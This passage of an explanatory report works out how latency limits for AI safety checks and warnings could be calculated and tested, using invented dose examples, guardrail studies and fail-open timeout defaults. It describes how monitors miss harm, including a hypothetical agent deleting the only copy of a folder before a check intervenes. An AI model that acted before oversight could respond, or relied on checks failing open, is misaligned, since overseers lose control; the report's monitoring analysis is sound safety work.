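Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed several changes to the new rules in autumn 2026. They want the system to use more than one kind of signal, such as a light and a sound, before handing over control, and to keep signalling until the handover is complete or called off. The warnings would become stronger if the person wasn't getting ready as expected. The system would give up control gradually and could take it back if the person wasn't driving safely.

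They also want better evidence that the person is ready. Instead of having to touch the steering wheel, the person would have to be physically able to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the request. Someone can touch a steering wheel while looking for a dropped phone, just as someone can press "approve" without reading a command.

The most important proposal for time limits is that when the person doesn't have enough time to take over safely, the car should move to a mitigated risk condition instead of starting to hand over control. In the earlier example, the car had 3.9 seconds before it needed to brake for the roadworks. If a safe handover takes longer than that, the car should start slowing down on its own, because a prompt takeover request would meet a latency limit but wouldn't make the handover safe.

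The chemical plant alarms that Akintoye and Harrow studied had the same weakness. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to stop before an irreversible payment when its overseer can't realistically review the payment in time, instead of sending an alert and continuing.

### Duties without a number of seconds

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be told certain things, such as that they are dealing with an AI system, by their first interaction or exposure. A parent asking about a dose would therefore see the notice before acting on the answer. But a standing notice like this can't replace a warning about a particular answer.

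Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. People must be able to intervene in how such a system operates, but the article doesn't specify how much time they must have. This flexibility accommodates different systems, since reviewing a job application takes much longer than stopping a machine. It also lets a developer provide a stop button that works instantly but an alert that comes too late for anyone to press it. A developer who wants the oversight to work would have to measure the time between the alert and the harmful step, then check whether people can understand the problem and press the button in that time.

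## How would a limit for an AI system be calculated and tested?

To set a limit in seconds, a regulator needs to know how many harmful cases would get through at each possible limit. Cases get through when the check misses them or the signal comes too late, and a single formula covers both causes.

### The unprotected share

Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that get no signal. The rest get one after a latency *L*, and the person then needs a time *R* to notice and understand it. (In the earlier comparison of holds and warnings, *L* stood for the loss.) If *A* is the act time, the signal fails whenever *A* is shorter than *L* + *R*, so

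unprotected share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × P(*A* < *L* + *R*)

If *R* is zero, the probability on the right is the exposed share.

Psychologists use almost the same formula for a laboratory task in which people press a button when an arrow appears, but must hold back if a second signal follows. They describe the task as a race, in which the person presses the button if pressing takes less time than the delay of the second signal plus the time needed to stop. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, added the cases in which the person never reacts to the second signal. Their formula has the same form as the one above, with the share of these *trigger failures* in place of *m*.

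An AI warning can fail in both ways, because the check may miss the harm or the person may miss the warning. If a share *g* of people never notice the warning, then

unprotected share = 1 − (1 − *m*) × (1 − *g*) × P(*A* ≥ *L* + *R*)

### A fast check, a slow check, or both

The numbers in this example are invented. The clock starts when a medicine dose appears on a parent's screen, and the act time is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The median is 6 seconds and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.6, so about two-thirds of parents act between 3.3 and 10.9 seconds. The share who have acted by time *t* is

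F(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t* / 6) / 0.6)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. For now, *R* and *g* are zero.

A fast check takes 0.5 seconds and misses 20% of wrong doses. Hardly any parents act within half a second, so this check leaves 20% of cases unprotected. A slow check takes 3 seconds and misses only 5%, but 12.4% of parents have acted by then. It therefore leaves 5% + 95% × 12.4%, or about 17%, of cases unprotected.

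The supplier could also run both checks. If the slow check catches everything that the fast one does, 80% of wrong doses get a warning at 0.5 seconds, another 15% get one at 3 seconds, and 5% get none. About 7% of wrong doses (5% + 15% × 12.4%) would then get through. Holding every dose until the slow check has finished would reduce that to 5%, but everyone would wait 3 seconds.

A one-second limit on every verdict would rule out the slow check, whether it ran alone or after the fast one. With only the fast check, the supplier would leave 20% of harmful cases unprotected, nearly three times as many as with both checks.

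How good each design looks depends on assumptions about people. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Unprotected share | Fast check | Slow check | Both | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 20% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| Median act time of 4 seconds | 20% | 35% | 10% | 5% |
| One second to notice and understand | 21% | 29% | 10% | 5% |
| 15% of parents never notice a warning | 32% | 29% | 21% | 5% |
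| One parent in five scans for the dose | 20% | 25% | 8% | 5% |

In the last row, a fifth of parents have a median act time of 2 seconds and the others 7.2, so the overall median is still 6. The slow check is slightly better than the fast one on the original assumptions, but a noticing time of only 0.3 seconds reverses that. In every row, running both checks is better than running either alone, and the hold leaves 5%.

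The figure of 15% for people who never notice is a guess, but the laboratory evidence makes it a modest one. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* cites trigger failure rates of 4% to 18% in the standard button-pressing task, and about 1% in its own version. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* found rates from 2.5% to 45%, depending on the person. The participants knew that a stop signal might come and were watching the screen for it, whereas a parent measuring out medicine has less reason to keep looking.

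### A latency target in practice

Some companies already set their own latency targets, and these can exclude slower checks that catch more. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber chose a model to check what users ask its AI agents and what the agents answer. The check holds each message until it has a verdict, and Uber wanted 90% of verdicts within 100 milliseconds so that users wouldn't notice the wait.

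The model Uber chose had a median latency of 95 milliseconds in the comparison and let through 15% of the attacks in one test set. A model with a median of 150 milliseconds let through only 7%, but was too slow for the target. At $20 an hour, the extra 55 milliseconds of a user's time are worth about three-hundredths of a cent. A better reason to reject the slower model is that it wrongly blocked up to 4% of legitimate requests, compared with up to 1% for the faster one. A company that applies the latency target first might never consider this difference.

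Slower checks aren't always more accurate. In *RealGuard* (2026), a classifier that takes 57 milliseconds scored slightly higher at recognising harmful requests than one that writes out its reasoning and takes 792 milliseconds, with an F1 of 82.8% against 81.0%. According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), checks that generate text typically take 200 to 600 milliseconds, while those that read a model's internal state take 45 to 90. A one-second limit on computing time would therefore allow most of these checks. It would mainly exclude those that reason at length or look something up, as a dose check would need to.

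### Why averages mislead

The example gave each check a fixed latency, but real latencies vary. To allow for this, calculate the share of people who have acted by each possible latency, then average those shares, weighted by how often each latency occurs:

P(*A* < *L* + *R*) = average of F(*L* + *R*) over all signals

Looking up F at the mean latency gives the wrong answer. Suppose 95% of signals take 0.5 seconds and 5% take 8 seconds, for a mean of 0.875 seconds. If every signal took exactly 0.875 seconds, 0.07% of parents would act before it arrived. But 68% of parents act within 8 seconds, so the slow signals alone leave 5% × 68%, or 3.4%, unprotected, which is about 50 times as many.

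This pattern can easily arise when a check depends on several services. If a dose check calls a classifier, a patient record, a drug database and two other services, and each is slow 1% of the time, at least one is slow in 4.9% of cases (1 − 0.99⁵). With 100 services, it would be 63%.

Real checks also sometimes take much longer than their median time. One version of the classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) has a median latency of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but one request in a hundred takes more than 326. That delay is harmless in a chat window, but if a check with a median of one second varied in the same proportion, one signal in a hundred would take about eight seconds or longer.

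Engineers often shorten the tail by sending a second copy of a late request to another machine and using whichever reply comes first. In the example, the supplier could send a copy of any request that hasn't finished after one second. If the two machines are slow independently of each other, the share of parents who act first falls from 3.4% to about 0.2%, and the copies add only 5% more work. This doesn't help if the case itself makes the check slow, because an ambiguous dose takes just as long on the second machine.

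The averaging formula also assumes that slow signals are equally common among people who act quickly and people who act slowly. Psychologists usually make the same assumption about the two racing times in the stopping task, though *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* develops models that drop it. With AI warnings, slow signals could be more common in either group. The 8-second signals leave only 1.2% unprotected if they all fall on long, complicated answers that parents take a median of 12 seconds to act on, but 4.7% if they all come during a surge of urgent questions with a median act time of 3 seconds. The supplier's latency report would look the same in both cases.

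### Adding false alarms and waiting

The design that leaves the fewest people unprotected isn't always the best one, since false alarms and waiting have costs too. The average cost of a design per answer is

*p* × *U* × *H* + *f* × *B* + *c* × *t*

where *p* is the probability that an answer is harmful, *U* is the unprotected share and *H* is the loss when someone acts on a harmful answer. As before, *f* is the false alarm rate, *c* is the cost of waiting one second and *t* is the wait. *B* is now the full cost of one false alarm.

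Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one dose in 10,000 is harmful and acting on it causes a loss of $5,000. The fast check raises a false alarm on 4% of good answers, the slow check on 1%, and the two together on 5%. A false warning costs 10 cents in time and worry, losing a good answer costs $1, and people's time is worth $20 an hour.

| Cents per answer | Harm | False alarms | Waiting | Total |
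|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Slow check | 8.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Both | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Hold | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

Running both checks costs least here. The hold becomes cheaper once the loss exceeds about $12,000, as the loss from a serious overdose easily does. If 15% of parents never notice a warning, that threshold falls to about $1,400. So whether people notice the warning can matter more to the choice than how quickly it appears.

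Waiting may do less harm than is assumed in the table. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to show its first words. The delay made little difference to how people used the assistant. Those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did, and many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

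The participants were recruited and had tasks to finish, so they had more reason to put up with a long wait than someone who could open another chatbot. None of the tasks was urgent. The ratings also suggest a possible risk of holds. If a pause makes an answer seem more carefully considered, a parent may trust a held dose more, including the 5% of wrong doses that the check missed. Tan and colleagues didn't test for this effect, so a supplier considering a hold should test for it.

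### Fixing the start and end events

As in the earlier examples, timing for a warning about a dose starts when the dose becomes visible. The event that ends the timing depends on who or what has to respond.

*Protect* (2025), which describes a commercial checking system, reports two latencies for each verdict. The first is the time until the label (safe or harmful) is ready, with a median of 65 milliseconds for text. The second is the time until the system finishes writing its explanation. For a hold, the clock should stop when the label is ready, because the software can then block the answer. For a warning, the clock should run until the parent can read what is wrong with the dose, since a red icon with no text may not stop anyone.

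With an agent, the test also has to record when the harm happens. *DreamGuard* (2026) measures the average time per call to its check, and counts an unsafe run as caught if the check intervenes at least once before the run ends. If an agent deletes the only copy of a folder in its third step and the check first intervenes in the ninth, that run counts as caught, and the average time per call could still be very low. To find the unprotected share, testers have to mark the harmful step in each run and count only the interventions that come before it.

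### Measuring act times

The best act times come from real use, as they did for the backup camera rule. A coding assistant can log when a user copies or runs its code. A medicine assistant can't detect when a parent uses the syringe, so its supplier would have to rely on parents who volunteer to be filmed or to press a button when they give a dose. These volunteers may well be more careful than other parents.

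The supplier should first measure how soon people act when no warning appears, because a warning changes behaviour. A new check can run in *shadow mode*, evaluating real traffic without showing the results. Uber tests new versions of its check this way. A supplier could log when each warning would have appeared and when the user acted, then count how often the action came first. This gives the exposed share directly, without assuming a lognormal distribution or that signal times are unrelated to action times. But it also leaves known harmful answers on the screen, so a supplier should do this only with harmless answers of the same kind, or keep the old check working in the meantime.

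Shadow mode can't show whether people notice the warning. To measure that, the supplier could randomly vary the delay of a low-stakes notice, such as a correction to a broken link, and record the share of people who still click the broken link. That share should fall as the delay gets shorter, approaching zero if everyone notices the correction or levelling off at about 15% if 15% of people never do.

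Matzke and colleagues warn that this method is impractical in the laboratory because measuring the level at the shortest delays takes too many trials. A chat service with millions of users would have enough trials. Matzke and colleagues also warn that ignoring trigger failures makes people's stopping times look longer than they are. A supplier that made this mistake might spend money on a faster check when people needed a more noticeable warning.

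### Measuring errors and latency

The miss rate *m* in the formula has to come from cases like those the rule is meant to cover. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested several safety classifiers, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. With ordinary harmless prompts, ShieldGemma caught between 80% and 95% of the harmful ones. With harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it had to be made less sensitive to stay at 1%, and it caught only 15% to 31%. Another classifier, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in both tests. For ShieldGemma, *m* could be 5% or 85% depending on the test set, a much larger difference than any plausible change in latency would make.

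Latency also depends on the conditions. Pal and colleagues measured how Uber's check responds as requests arrive faster on a single chip:

| | 5 requests a second | 50 requests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Median | at least 19 ms | at most 25 ms |
| 90th percentile | at least 57 ms | at most 61 ms |
| 99th percentile | 77 ms | 104 ms |

The median and 90th-percentile latencies hardly change, but the 99th percentile passes 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second, even though the chip is never more than 65% busy. The check still meets Uber's target, which applies to the 90th percentile. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. The medians are far below the 95 milliseconds that Pal and colleagues give for the same model in their earlier comparison, presumably because the set-up was different. A latency figure is therefore of little use to a regulator without its test conditions.

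A test should also include a system that has just restarted, as the camera test does. Every request to Uber's check begins with the same instructions, which make up about 93% of the model's input. The system saves time by keeping the processed instructions in memory. After a restart, that memory is presumably empty, and the first request would mean processing about 14 times as much text as usual. Changing the instructions would have the same effect. A supplier can avoid the problem by sending the check a few dummy requests before any real ones, but a regulator would have to test a freshly restarted system to find out whether the supplier does this.

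Testers should also count the cases that never reach the check. Uber's system rejects the 2.1% of requests that are too long, partly to keep them from slowing down the others. This is sensible, but it also removes what would probably be the slowest cases from the latency figures. In a compliance test, an unchecked case should count as a refusal if the user gets nothing and as a miss if the answer goes through.

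The number of tests depends on how reliable the signal has to be. If a check meets the limit in *n* independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that it meets the limit at least a fraction *q* of the time when

*q*ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 59 tests for 95% reliability, 299 for 99%, and 2,995 for 99.9%. If only one real dose in 10,000 is wrong, collecting 299 warnings from ordinary use would take about three million answers, so testers would have to plant wrong doses in test accounts. They should also spread the tests over different days and loads, because results from a quiet Sunday morning are weak evidence of how the service performs on a busy Monday evening.

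### Choosing the limit

Real-time systems engineers classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses one. A system must never miss a *hard* deadline, such as the time limit for inflating an airbag. A result that misses a *firm* deadline is useless, while one that misses a *soft* deadline loses value gradually. A warning about a dose has a firm deadline for each parent, because it is useless once the parent has given the medicine. Across thousands of parents the deadline is soft, because each extra tenth of a second makes the warning too late for a few more of them.

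For a hard deadline, engineers try to calculate the longest time the system could take. This is rarely possible for a check that runs on a busy shared server and sends its result over the internet. For such a check, engineers have to specify what fraction of signals must meet the limit and what happens to those that miss it.

One way to set the limit is to decide what share of people may act before a signal that meets it. The limit is then the time by which that share has acted, minus the noticing time, which is how long people need to notice and understand the signal. In the example, 5% of parents have acted after 2.2 seconds, so the limit is 2.2 seconds with no noticing time and 1.2 seconds if parents need a second to notice and understand the warning. If their median act time is also 4 seconds instead of 6, the limit falls to half a second. If no accurate check can be that fast, a hold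 makes more sense than a very short limit.

The share of signals that must meet the limit matters as much as the number of seconds. If a share *s* may be late, and the regulator assumes the worst about those, the share of people who act first is at most

*s* + (1 − *s*) × F(limit + *R*)

With a 2-second limit and no noticing time, this is 8.2% if 95% of signals must be on time and 4.3% if 99% must be. Allowing 5% of signals to be late can therefore cause more damage than everything that happens within the two seconds.

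*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) proposes a check for AI systems that send messages to traffic. It first sets a 3% budget for false alarms and chooses a threshold that gives 2.7% false alarms and 2.0% misses. It then compares the 95th-percentile latency, 118 milliseconds, with a safety limit of 150 milliseconds. Starting with the error rates is sensible, but a 95th percentile below the limit means that up to one message in twenty could exceed it, which may be too many in traffic.

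### Setting the timeout default

A limit needs a rule for checks that haven't finished in time, and a poorly chosen rule can make people less safe than having no limit. In the earlier example, 5% of warnings took 8 seconds and 3.4% of parents acted too soon. Suppose the supplier meets a one-second limit by abandoning any check that takes longer. Every warning that appears is on time, but 5% of the wrong doses that the check would have caught get no warning, including the 1.6% where a late warning would still have helped. If the supplier instead replaces each unchecked dose with a note to ask a pharmacist, almost all of these parents are protected. The note also replaces about 5% of the correct doses, assuming that the check is slow equally often on those.

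A test should count an abandoned check as a miss, because some systems release the answer by default. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the same success code as a filtered one, and the error message appears in a separate field. An application that doesn't check that field will show unfiltered text as if it had passed.

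Other software makes the choice more explicit. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can send a request to an outside check for approval before carrying it out. SUSE's *Policy evaluation timeout protection* explains that if the check doesn't answer within a set time, Kubernetes treats it as failed. The administrator then has two options, listed in caas-team's *webhookController.mutatingWebhookConfiguration*. "Ignore" lets the request proceed, and "Fail" rejects it.

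Even an explicit default may never take effect if the timeout is too long. *VPA webhook timeout prevents all pods from starting* (Smith, 2021) describes a fault in a Kubernetes add-on that adjusts how much computing power each program gets. Kubernetes was supposed to start new programs without the add-on if it was slow or unreachable. But the add-on's timeout was so long that the whole request failed before Kubernetes stopped waiting, so no new programs could start. An AI check with several parts could fail in the same way. If it has to answer within 5 seconds but waits up to 10 seconds for a drug database, a slow database will make it miss the limit before it can use its default. The time allowed for each part has to fit within the limit and leave enough time to display the result. A regulator can test this by disconnecting the database and checking what the parent sees.

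### Measuring again

An unchanged check that meets the limit at first may later fail it if users start to act sooner. If parents come to trust the assistant and their median act time falls from 6 seconds to 4, the slow check in the example leaves 35% unprotected instead of 17%, with the same latency. A faster model or a new button for copying an answer could have a similar effect. The supplier should repeat the act time measurements after any change to the interface or the model, and at regular intervals in between.

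Error rates also need fresh measurements, because the number of warnings is not a reliable measure of them. If a check used to flag 1% of answers and now flags 3%, there may be more harmful answers or more false alarms. Pal and colleagues make this distinction for Uber's check. A stronger model judges a sample of real messages without seeing what the check decided, and people then review the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree. Reviewing agreements takes extra work, but it is the only way to find mistakes that both models make.

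In production, Uber's check lets through fewer than 2% of the messages it should block and blocks fewer than 1% of those it should allow. On the researchers' own test set, the best configuration had rates of 4.7% and 3.6%. The test set contains many deliberately difficult cases, which probably explains much of the difference. A regulator may want test-set figures to compare suppliers on the same cases, and production figures to see what happens to their users.

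### The inputs that are missing

Computing time is the best-known input for current AI systems, and many papers report it to the millisecond. It is also one of the least important inputs for a chat assistant, because people take seconds to act. Error rates are available for general categories of harm but are much scarcer for specific dangers, such as a wrong dose for a child.

There is much less evidence about people. No one seems to have published a distribution of how soon people act on a chat assistant's advice, or measured how many notice a correction that appears after the answer. It also appears to be unknown whether people in a hurry tend to get the slower warnings. Suppliers could measure some of this within weeks, since they already log when people copy an answer, run a command or close the window. They may hesitate to publish the results, because it would be embarrassing if a large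 share of people acted before a warning arrived. A regulator could require suppliers to report these measurements before it sets any limit in seconds.

Until those measurements exist, a limit on warnings depends largely on guesses about people. A limit on how long a hold may last requires fewer guesses, because a hold stops the same harmful answers no matter how soon people act.
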